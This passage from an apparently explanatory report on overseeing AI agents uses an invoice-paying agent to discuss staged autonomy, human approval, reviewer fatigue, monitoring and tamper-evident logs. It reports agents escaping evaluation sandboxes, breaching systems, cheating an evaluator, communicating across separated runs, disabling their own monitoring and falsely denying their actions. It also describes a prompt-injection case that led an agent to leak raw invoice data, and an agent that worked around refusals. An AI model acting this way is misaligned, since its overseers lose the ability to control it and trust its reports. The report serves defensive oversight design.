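Users, systems and tools are the things IMDA suggests widening. GovTech's order is sensible because it built the controls for the second phase before it needed them. But the account contains no error rates, no criteria for ending the first phase and no example of a rollback, so other organisations can copy the order of the steps but would have to work out for themselves when to take each one.

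GovTech widened agents' autonomy in one respect. Approving many commands put a heavy mental load on developers, so GovTech let them choose sandboxes built into the operating system, in which an agent can run some commands without asking each time. The account mentions no improvement in the agents' record, so this justification differs from the World Economic Forum's, under which an agent earns autonomy through performance. The decision can still be a good one, since a sandbox may contain a bad command more reliably than a distracted reviewer would.

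### How many clean cases are enough

Neither the agencies nor IMDA specifies how many cases an agent must handle correctly before it may be given more autonomy. The World Economic Forum has organisations set thresholds by risk tier and choose the figures themselves. Leaving the figures open is reasonable in guidance for every kind of workflow, but the manufacturer still needs one and can calculate it.

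Suppose the agent gets a share p of its invoices wrong. The chance that it handles n independent invoices without a single error is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less and the company nevertheless finds no errors, it can exclude an error rate of p or more at 95% confidence. Solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small values of p this is close to 3/p.

To choose p, the manufacturer can start from the losses it is willing to bear, say €700 a month on routine invoices. If each error costs €100 in staff time to fix, it can accept seven errors a month, or 0.1% of 7,000 invoices. Ruling out that error rate takes 2,995 clean invoices, which arrive in under half a month. If each error instead means a lost payment of €10,000, the tolerable rate falls to 0.001%, and the company needs 299,572 clean invoices, which takes about 43 months.

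| Cost of one error | Highest tolerable error rate | Clean invoices needed | Time at 7,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 1% | 299 | Just over a day |
| €100 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 13 days |
| €1,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 | Just over 4 months |
| €10,000 | 0.001% | 299,572 | About 43 months |

A larger company with the same monthly loss budget would not reach that point sooner. With ten times as many invoices, it would collect evidence ten times as fast, but it would also have to rule out an error rate ten times lower. At any volume, the wait in months is roughly three times the cost of one error divided by the monthly budget.

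Observation can therefore justify autonomy where the important errors are common and minor, but not where they are rare and severe. The manufacturer does better to limit the damage a severe error can do than to wait for proof that it is rare. If the payment tool rejects any invoice above €1,000, the agent cannot lose €10,000 in one payment, and four months of evidence is enough. The company could raise the cap later, so autonomy would still widen in stages, according to the size of the payment.

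The manufacturer already has years of paid invoices and could quickly run 300,000 of them through the sandbox. That would be a good test for common mistakes, but it would not establish an error rate of one in 100,000, because the test can only compare the agent with what staff did at the time, and staff probably made mistakes more often than that. Old invoices also contain none of the frauds that criminals will devise to deceive an agent.

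### What can spoil the count

A case counts as clean only if somebody checked it and found it correct. At three minutes each, 2,995 checks take about 150 hours and 299,572 take about 15,000 hours. If the checkers miss half of all errors, the company needs about 5,990 apparently clean cases instead of 2,995 to rule out the same 0.1% error rate.

The company must also fix the number of cases in advance. A single error in the sample need not end the attempt, but it raises the requirement for a 0.1% error rate to about 4,740 cases. The company cannot restart the count after every error without changing anything, because even a poor agent will eventually produce 2,995 clean cases in a row by luck.

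The formula is valid only if the invoices are independent, and often they are not. One supplier's new layout could cause 200 identical errors in a week, after months without an error on that supplier's invoices. If the 7,000 invoices come from a few hundred suppliers, they provide much less information than 7,000 independent invoices would. Fraud violates the assumption of independence even more, because an attacker who finds an invoice that deceives the agent will send more like it.

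A new model, tool or data source restarts the count of cases, because the old cases came from a different system. For this reason, the World Economic Forum requires evidence to refer to one specific configuration. IMDA matches the review to the size of the change, so refining a prompt may need only a light review, while a new model may need a full one. A changed prompt can alter the error rate too, but few companies could start again after every edit. They can instead rerun a stored set of invoices with known answers to check quickly whether the agent still handles familiar cases correctly, then return it to the approval stage for a shorter period. For severe errors, having to restart makes the whole approach nearly unworkable. GovTech added a new assistant after six months, and a company that waits 43 months will probably have changed its model several times.

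Agents may also behave differently when someone is evaluating them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of this and recommend testing at different levels of autonomy and under varied conditions. Results from the approval stage are therefore imperfect evidence of how an agent will act alone, even if nothing else has changed. Random checks during live operation help, as long as the agent cannot tell which invoices staff will check.

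Whoever owns the workflow often wants the evidence to support giving the agent more autonomy, because the early stages cost money and the savings come at the end. Stability Solutions, a company in IMDA's collection, has employees vet what outsiders write before its public-facing agent receives it. It expects to drop this check as the agent becomes safer and more reliable, but the case study does not specify what result would justify doing so. If a company wrote down a threshold beforehand, it would at least notice when it was lowering its own standard. The separate risk owner that the World Economic Forum recommends also helps, provided that this person does not report to the one whose budget benefits. The Forum also tells organisations to settle in advance what happens when the risk owner and the operations owner disagree.

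### Whether the early stages are safe

The staged approach assumes that an agent can do least harm at the beginning, which an incident in 2026 shows is not guaranteed. Between May and July, agents in cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got past the restrictions meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, reports in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no human directed the individual steps.

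OpenAI writes that the tests took place in a sandbox "with certain safeguards disabled", so that the results would reflect what the models could do. It also says that the guardrails it uses in production would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, the agents were under weaker controls during the tests than they would be in ordinary use.

The disclosed damage was limited. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal datasets, and it found no evidence of changes to its public models. But an outside expert told Scientific American that models have become powerful enough for failures in evaluation to affect real systems.

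Observers disagree about the cause. The UN panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. The panel is more worried that today's training may give agents aims of their own, and that such agents will deliberately break safety rules and cover up what they did. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. A better-run sandbox should largely solve a failure of oversight, but if agents can learn to plan around safeguards, a sandbox that holds today may fail with the next model. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and points out that stopping this activity does not show that people will keep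 control of more capable agents.

The incident is evidence that a sandbox, like any other control, can fail. It is poor evidence that an accounts department's pilot with invoices is dangerous, because OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of a highly capable research model, whereas the manufacturer has no reason to switch off safeguards or reward its agent for breaking into things. IMDA asks organisations to weigh the realism of a test against the risk of giving an agent access too early to tools that affect the real world. The manufacturer could keep its production safeguards on throughout the test, supply fake bank details, and have someone try to break out of the sandbox before the agent goes in.

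The test also needs a trigger for stopping. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that OpenAI missed several chances, beginning in late May, to spot the activity. When an agent in live use does something unexpected, the company can move it back a stage, but there is no stage before the sandbox, so there the company has to halt the test until it understands what happened.

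The incident also undermines calculations based on the number of clean cases, which assume that the cases are independent and accurately scored. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that agents communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, and that they cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it. An ordinary invoice agent is unlikely to do either, but a company that relies on a count of test results should confirm that the runs were separate and that the agent could not alter its own score.

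## Placing human approval where it works

Even if the invoice agent eventually schedules routine payments on its own, a person will still review the 2,000 invoices a month that have discrepancies or unusually large amounts. Each one stops at a checkpoint, where the agent must wait for approval. The checkpoint prevents a wrong payment only if the reviewer notices the error, and in recent experiments reviewers often missed errors.

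### Where the checkpoints go

IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as sending a message or making a payment. It also recommends approval when an agent does something unusual for it, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give examples from computer networks, including resetting systems and deleting critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. That rule would have given someone a chance to refuse the malicious insider's request to clean up the firewall logs.

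Under the joint guidance, designers or operators decide where to place checkpoints, never the agent. IMDA would also let users add their own, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount. The agencies do want the agent to stop and call in a person when a situation is uncertain, which is consistent with their rule as long as the agent can add checkpoints but never remove them. The manufacturer should not rely much on the agent to do this because, as the agencies acknowledge, language models often give a plausible answer when they lack the knowledge. The fixed tests that already sort the invoices are a better trigger for human approval.

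### What the reviewer sees, and what happens if nobody answers

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear, and to include useful extra information such as the action's risk, but not long logs. A simple yes or no is enough for some actions. For an agent's plan, letting the reviewer edit it may be more productive, and for high-risk actions the organisation can require a written reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the request should also show whether the action can be undone.

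A short approval request can leave out the fact that matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and may send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless unless the approver can see the file's history.

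They tested four versions of the approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The last column of the table applies the volunteers' median decision times to the manufacturer's 2,000 invoices.

| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time | Time for 2,000 |
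|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 9 hours |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 13 hours |
| Details, original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 21 hours |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 18 hours |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Rearranging the facts may also have helped, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Even with the best version, reviewers approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions in a session that lasted only 20 minutes.

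IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action by default if no reviewer answers or if the organisation has no approval policy for it. For the manufacturer, this means the invoice stays unpaid until someone looks at it, and a late payment is usually cheaper to put right than a payment to a fraudster. Refusal can also cause harm if it interrupts an agent halfway through moving records between two databases, so designers need to choose points where the agent can safely stop. A refusal should also cover other ways of reaching the same result. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach.

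### Checkpoints at Tencent and X0PA

Two of IMDA's case studies describe approval rules in detail. Engineers at Tencent, the Chinese technology company behind WeChat, use a coding agent called CodeBuddy. It can read files without approval, but it needs approval to change a file, make a network request or run a shell command, a typed instruction that can do almost anything on a computer. Approval to change a file lasts for that session, while approval to run a shell command is permanent for the project or the command. Rules set to "allow", "ask" or "deny" govern outside tools. Users and organisations can relax the defaults for a low-risk project and tighten them for one that involves live systems.

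When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it adds an explanation in plain language. For a database backup, it states where the compressed copy will go and that the original will not change. This should help reviewers who cannot read the command, but the explanation is worded as the agent's own account and could be wrong. Hossain and colleagues' design instead takes its facts from a separate record of what the agent did.

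The permanent approval for shell commands is the weakest of Tencent's rules, because a later command can resemble an approved one and do something else. Tencent tries to catch such commands with monitoring. If a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation, and a similar command also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt for approval again. The protection then depends on software detecting that the second command is suspicious.

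X0PA sells recruitment software whose agents score and rank job candidates. Recruiters and hiring managers still make the shortlisting and final selection decisions, which matter most to candidates. They see the reasons for each ranking, can override it, and are trained on where the agents tend to go wrong, for example with unusual careers. But a recruiter who works down a ranked list may never look closely at someone near the bottom, and a recruiter who sees the score first may go along with it. Having recruiters assess a sample of candidates without the scores would show how much this happens. Neither company's case study includes figures on how often reviewers reject a proposal, or how often those rejections are correct.

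### How well people review agents' work

Reviewers can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable. Requests that come too often can also cause alert fatigue, where reviewers stop paying attention. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, warns in *AI Standards for Global Impact* that too many requests can lead to rushed approvals and eventually cause oversight to fail.

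The largest recent experiment on fatigue is from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

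The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Reports from ordinary use also suggest a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files partly to user review. In 80 of those 105, users had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

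People miss errors even in short sessions, so fatigue is not the whole explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

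Skill seemed to matter in that experiment, although the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects, and the six beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This supports IMDA's advice that reviewers should know the subject they are reviewing. It also suggests that the manufacturer should be careful with reassuring signals, such as a green tick beside "matches order". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct.

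In other cases the reviewer sees what the agent wants to do and allows it anyway. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Participants who set rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points fewer. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some of them may have wanted it to.

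Better displays and training are of limited help to human reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an agent's steps on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Older research summarised in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) found that automation bias affected experts too, and that training or instructions did not prevent it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act nevertheless makes awareness of this bias part of human oversight for high-risk systems.

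Changing how much effort a correction takes may be more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. If the manufacturer's reviewers can approve a payment with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the software encourages them to approve. IMDA's written reason for high-risk actions avoids this problem if reviewers must give one whether they approve or reject.

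### The cost of 2,000 approvals

At three minutes each, 2,000 approvals take 100 hours a month, or roughly two-thirds of a full-time job. If the 7,000 routine invoices needed approval as well, the total would be 450 hours, or about three full-time jobs, and the agent would save little. A company that wants careful review therefore has to limit how many decisions it sends to reviewers.

Checking 2,000 invoices over 20 working days means 100 a day, or five hours of continuous work for one person. Two people could each check 50 in two and a half hours and spend the rest of the day on other work. Anthropic's figure of 50 requests is a reason to keep sessions short, but it is not a safe limit for invoices, because checking an invoice is a different task from making a quick decision about a command.

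The manufacturer could also combine decisions. If a supplier's new price list causes 60 identical discrepancies, a reviewer can check the price list once. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run individual actions. People may examine larger decisions more closely, or they may have more opinions about plans. The risk of combining decisions is that one careless approval would release 60 wrong payments.

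### Why the override rate can mislead

To check whether oversight still works, IMDA suggests tracking the override rate, the share of an agent's proposed actions that reviewers reject or change. It warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But a low rate may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. Three hypothetical months at the manufacturer, each with 2,000 proposed payments, have the same override rate.

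| Wrong payments proposed | Wrong payments caught | Correct payments rejected | Override rate | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.1% | 0% |

In the first month eight wrong payments go out, in the second none, and in the third all ten. If e is the share of proposals that are wrong, d the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct proposals that they reject, then:

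override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The company observes only the left-hand side, so it cannot work out d. Tracking the override rate over time does not solve this, because the rate falls whether the agent improves or the reviewers get tired. This is a particular danger under graduated autonomy, because a manager could take a falling rate as evidence that the agent is ready for more freedom when in fact the reviewers have stopped checking.

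IMDA also suggests monitoring response times and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Response times are useful because participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent much longer when they found a defect. A reviewer who gets through 2,000 invoices in nine hours is probably not checking them. But a slow reviewer may still be looking at the wrong thing, and comparing reviewers won't reveal a problem if the whole team approves everything.

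### Planting errors to test the reviewers

The manufacturer can measure d by planting invoices it knows are wrong. If it plants 50 and the reviewers catch 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. If they catch only 10, the estimate is 20%, with an interval of about 11% to 33%. Fifty planted errors are therefore enough to distinguish attentive reviewers from inattentive ones, but too few to distinguish a catch rate of 75% from one of 85%.

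The manufacturer can also use this figure to estimate how many real errors its reviewers missed when they caught two. At a catch rate of 80%, two catches suggest about 2.5 errors in total, so roughly one wrong payment goes out every two months. At 20%, they suggest about ten errors, eight of which went out. A count this small varies by chance, so the company should combine several months of data before relying on the estimate.

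Such tests are common in other fields. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US airport security, software adds images of fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. The paper proposes similar tests for the people who review AI agents inside AI companies, and found no company that had published one.

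Reviewers catch planted errors more easily when those errors are common. Fifty in one month would make up 2.5% of the manufacturer's queue, while real errors make up 0.1% to 0.5%. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of the cases they were looking for when those cases were rarer. Planting five a month would be more realistic, but the test would take ten months instead of one. Pistillo and colleagues add that reviewers may behave differently when they suspect a test, so the result probably overstates how many real errors they catch.

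The result also depends on which errors the manufacturer plants. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved between 8% and 75% of hidden defects, depending on the task. If all 50 planted invoices have an extra zero in the amount, a score of 80% is weak evidence that reviewers would catch subtle fraud. The manufacturer should include difficult cases, such as a plausible delivery record for goods that never arrived, and report the catch rate for each kind. It must also make sure the payment system blocks every planted invoice, even if a reviewer approves it.

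### Whether approval is the essential safeguard

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call human oversight one of the "essential prerequisites" for using agents, while IMDA writes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". These positions are closer than they sound. The agencies also list rigorous monitoring as a prerequisite and require prior approval only for high-impact actions, and IMDA still wants people to approve significant actions. Neither document settles how much protection an organisation should expect from that approval.

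Scale is a problem for human review. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of its own agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. The manufacturer's queue is far smaller, but reviewing it still takes 100 hours a month.

Automated monitoring can check every action without fatigue. IMDA suggests alerts at fixed thresholds (such as repeated failed tool calls), statistical methods that detect unusual behaviour, and agents that monitor other agents. For the manufacturer, a useful alert would flag a run of invoices just below the amount that requires approval. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not fall as sessions went on. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands that the check had allowed, so adding human review would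 have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

This is strong evidence against asking people to approve every routine command, but weaker evidence against asking them to approve a few important decisions, because the testers were clicking through many small requests. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's automated check also missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to defeat it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. The check also fits awkwardly with the joint guidance, because a model applies the rules about which actions may proceed, although people write those rules and the model is separate from the acting agent.

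An alert that only notifies a person depends on that person judging well and acting quickly. In one group of Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. IMDA proposes matching the response to the risk, so that minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may halt the agent until someone has assessed the situation. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that blocked suspicious actions outright. With one agent, it reduced the share of unsafe actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%.

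However, people who rely on good monitoring can lose their own skills. Gan and Gan cite a study of doctors who began using AI in colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Their detection rate in procedures without the AI then fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so lost skill may not be the only cause. The manufacturer can guard against a similar decline by having staff decide 100 of the 2,000 invoices each month before they see the agent's proposal. At three minutes each, that would take five of the 100 hours.

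## Keeping records from which an action can be reconstructed

Some wrong payments will get past both the invoice agent and the person who approves its work. When the manufacturer discovers one, perhaps weeks later, it has to establish what the agent did, what information it acted on and who gave it permission. It can do this only from records it was already keeping. The codes for deployers largely agree on what to record, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge how hard it is to keep such records well.

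### Who acted, and for whom

If the invoice agent uses an accounts clerk's login, the log attributes every payment to the clerk, and nobody can later tell which payments the agent made. IMDA therefore wants each agent to have a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically. The organisation should tie that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A supervising agent cannot be held accountable for a mistake, so a company that chooses a supervising agent still has to trace the chain of supervision up to a person.

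The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys, secret codes it uses to sign its requests. If three agents share a key, the log shows only that one of the three acted, and anyone who steals the key can pose as any of them. The agencies also recommend a registry that lists every approved agent and its role. Other systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry. The organisation should periodically compare the registry with the agents that are actually running, to find any that have been forgotten.

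The record must also show whose authority the agent was using. IMDA wants it to distinguish between an agent acting independently and one acting for a particular user. Casper and Mindermann report that the OpenID Foundation, which works on login standards, similarly argues that agents should stop acting as if they were the user and instead prove who they are and what the user has allowed them to do. When one agent delegates work to another, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the delegated permission to have an expiry time and each grant in the chain to be recorded.

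The log should show which permissions were in force when each action occurred. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent keeps using permissions that the system checked only at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component uses those permissions to reach account functions that should require a new check each time.

Agents are harder to identify when a system creates them for a single task and deletes them soon afterwards. Casper and Mindermann consider permanent credentials unworkable for these agents and recommend temporary ones. A log entry about an agent that existed for 40 seconds is of little use unless the log also records which agent created it and why. Other agents keep running after the user who authorised them has logged off. Casper and Mindermann leave each organisation to decide whether the agent's credentials then expire, transfer to someone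 else or need renewal. IMDA concedes that current login systems, which are designed around one individual, do not work well for agents that serve several people with different permissions.

### One wrong payment, field by field

Casper and Mindermann ask agent developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add the information the agent retrieved, changes of identity or privilege, and human-readable results of tool calls. IMDA advises organisations to decide first what the log is for, and to prioritise risky activities such as payments. A payment record also needs at least a reference to the model and prompt versions in use.

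Suppose that on 14 October the agent processes an invoice for 400 valves at €60 each. The €24,000 total is unusually large, so the payment needs approval, and a reviewer gives it. In November a stock count shows that only 240 valves arrived. The manufacturer has overpaid by €9,600 and consults the record.

| Field | Entry for this payment | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and reference | 14 October, 10:42; payment 88213 | Which log entries belong to this payment, and in what order? |
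| Agent identity | Invoice agent 2; the head of accounts answers for it | Which agent acted, and who is responsible for it? |
| Delegated authority | May pay registered suppliers for the accounts department; large amounts need approval; finance director's grant expires 31 December | Did the agent have permission to do this? |
| Configuration | Model version, prompt 14, permission set 6 | Did a recent change cause the error? |
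| Trigger | Supplier 0412's invoice: 400 valves, €24,000 | Did an invoice start the task, or somebody's instruction? |
| Data retrieved | Order: 400 valves. Delivery record, version 1: 400 received | Did the agent misread the data, or was the data wrong? |
| Tool call | Pay €24,000 to supplier 0412 | What exactly did the agent ask the payment system to do? |
| Refusals | 10:41: payment tool refused the same call for lack of approval | Did the agent try anything it had no permission for? |
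| Approval | Reviewer 7 approved at 11:05; the screen showed matching quantities | Who let the payment through, and what did that person know? |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment at 11:06 | Did the money leave, and when? |

In this case, the log's data field shows that the agent retrieved version 1 of the delivery record, which said 400. On 16 October the warehouse noticed that someone had typed in the ordered quantity instead of counting the boxes, and by November the record said 240. The agent and the reviewer both saw matching figures, so the manufacturer should change how the warehouse books deliveries. If the log had stored only the record's reference number, investigators would have found the corrected version and blamed the agent for misreading it.

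Staff can use other fields to rule out explanations. If the manufacturer had revised the prompt on 12 October, the new wording would be a likely cause, and staff could use the configuration field to list every payment made under it. The refusal at 10:41 is probably harmless, since the agent then asked for approval. If there were fifty such refusals a week, the agent would probably be trying regularly to pay without approval. A log of only completed payments would not show this pattern.

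Most people affected by an agent's work will not want to read technical logs. Casper and Mindermann cite a proposal from OpenAI for an "action ledger", a list where users can check what an agent did for them without having to approve each step.

### Protecting the record

An agent that can edit its own log could erase the record of a mistake, and so could an attacker who has taken control of the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend isolating agents in environments from which they cannot write to the logs. Other software, such as the payment tool or a gateway between the agent and the company's systems, has to make the entries. IMDA suggests that the Model Context Protocol could provide such a gateway between agents and tools and log everything that passes through it. An agent's own report is not sufficient evidence of what it did. In October 2026,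 OpenAI described an agent that had falsely denied its actions, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The log still contains some text written by the agent, such as the parameters of a tool call or a message to a supplier. The manufacturer should mark which entries come from the agent and which come from other systems. In the valve record, the agent supplied only the contents of its tool calls.

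The agencies' rule that a person must approve any request to delete logs protects against careless or manipulated agents, but a dishonest administrator could simply approve the deletion. IMDA goes further and wants organisations to make it impossible to delete the records of an agent's failures. Where somebody could still alter the log, cryptography can at least expose the change. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and in practice nobody can find a second text that produces the same code. The log gives each entry r a code h that also depends on the code before it:

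hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes €24,000 to €14,400 in entry 500, the code for that entry changes and no longer matches entry 501. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later code. An administrator who controls the whole log could do that in seconds, so the manufacturer should regularly deposit the latest code somewhere the administrator cannot reach, for instance with its auditor.

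Casper and Mindermann describe an IBM framework that would tie every action of an agent, from plan to tool call, to a cryptographic chain of evidence. They also report that Alibaba Cloud already keeps tamper-evident logs of the creation, change and retrieval of agents' credentials.

A chain of codes can show that someone altered an entry, but not whether the entry was true or whether every action produced one. In the agencies' scenario of the procurement agent, where an attacker worked under a trusted agent's identity, the chain would have preserved the misleading entries unchanged. Recording where each request came from would have helped more, because the requests came through a minor tool that was not meant to change contracts.

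### Terminal 3's payroll log

The most detailed account of a protected log in IMDA's collection comes from Terminal 3, whose payroll agent works under a monthly credential from the head of human resources. The credential sets which records the agent may use, the most it may pay, the government contribution rates and the limits on expense claims. Each step, including any action the protected hardware blocks, goes into a ledger that Terminal 3 calls immutable and that others can verify cryptographically.

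This ledger would show an investigator exactly what the agent was authorised to do in a given month and what it tried to do beyond that. But if the head of human resources enters an outdated contribution rate, the resulting mistake will be authorised, and the ledger will record it completely and verifiably. The cap on the transfer is also fairly loose, because Terminal 3 sets it at total base salary plus a buffer. With a 5% buffer on €1 million in salaries, the payroll could be €50,000 too high without exceeding the cap, although the other limits might catch the error.

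Terminal 3 sells data privacy infrastructure, so the case study also advertises the company's product. The case study explains how the log works but doesn't describe any incident in which someone had to rely on it.

### What logs miss or bury

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners admit that agents' logs are often very large, repetitive and full of material that is useless for oversight. If the invoice agent takes 12 steps per invoice and rereads 160 kilobytes of instructions, documents and earlier results at each step, a complete log would hold about 1.9 megabytes per payment, or some 640 printed pages. The agent handles 9,000 invoices a month, so the logs would total 17 gigabytes a month. Storing this much text is cheap, but finding the one line about 400 valves would take a lot of work.

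Much of the text is repeated because each step includes the ones before it. The manufacturer can store each document once, have the log entries refer to it, and add a ten-field record on top for quick reading. The agencies recommend logging methods that save storage without losing critical information, but nobody knows beforehand which information will be critical. For example, the version number of a delivery record may seem unnecessary, but it matters if the warehouse later corrects the record.

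In another of the agencies' scenarios, several agents plan, retrieve data for and carry out a payment approval, and each logs only its own part. When the payment turns out to be wrong, nobody can tell which agent or design choice was responsible. The agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents. This requires every agent to pass on the same reference number, and IMDA points to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing a request through several systems. Casper and Mindermann make whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the records coherent. That is clear enough inside one company, but if a supplier's agent negotiates with the manufacturer's agent, there may be no single operator to do it.

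Tools can also act outside the company's monitoring. A scheduling service from another vendor might pass data on and leave no trace in the manufacturer's log. IMDA advises organisations to ask vendors for logs of tool calls and access, and to choose another product or narrow the agent's work if vendors cannot provide these logs. The manufacturer's bank statement is an independent record of payments, so comparing it with the log daily would reveal any payment that has no log entry. There is no equivalent record for data that a tool has copied.

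Investigators cannot fill these gaps by running the agent again. The agencies warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and its context and surroundings change. Reruns can help estimate how often the agent makes a certain mistake, but they may not reproduce what it did in October. If the agent makes the mistake once in 1,000 runs, there is a 98% chance that none of 20 reruns will show it, and the manufacturer might wrongly clear the agent. The vendor may also have withdrawn the model by the time investigators try to rerun it.

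### Personal data in the log

A detailed log collects personal data, such as the name, home address and bank account that may appear on a self-employed electrician's invoice. IMDA warns that systems of several agents are more likely to log sensitive data by accident, because the agents share context and intermediate results. Casper and Mindermann report that Google treats logs as a target for attackers because they can contain such data. Stealing a log that copies everything an agent has read could expose more than breaching any one of the systems the agent read from.

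Investigators want complete records that nobody can delete, but data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than necessary. Other laws set minimum periods for keeping certain logs. IMDA asks for both complete audit trails and respect for privacy policies, and largely leaves organisations to reconcile the two.

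One partial solution is to keep personal data out of the permanent log. Each entry would contain the supplier code, the amount and a hash of the invoice, while the invoice would be kept in a separate store with its own access rules and deletion date. As long as a copy of the invoice exists, the hash proves which invoice the agent read. Once the manufacturer deletes it, the log still shows who approved the payment, but no one can check what the agent read. The manufacturer should therefore find out how long errors usually take to be discovered before it sets the deletion date.

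Hashing alone is weak protection for short items such as bank account numbers, because a computer can try possible numbers until one produces the same hash. The hash therefore needs a secret key as well. Terminal 3 avoids much of the problem by never giving the agent salaries or bank details, so they cannot pass from the agent's context into a log.

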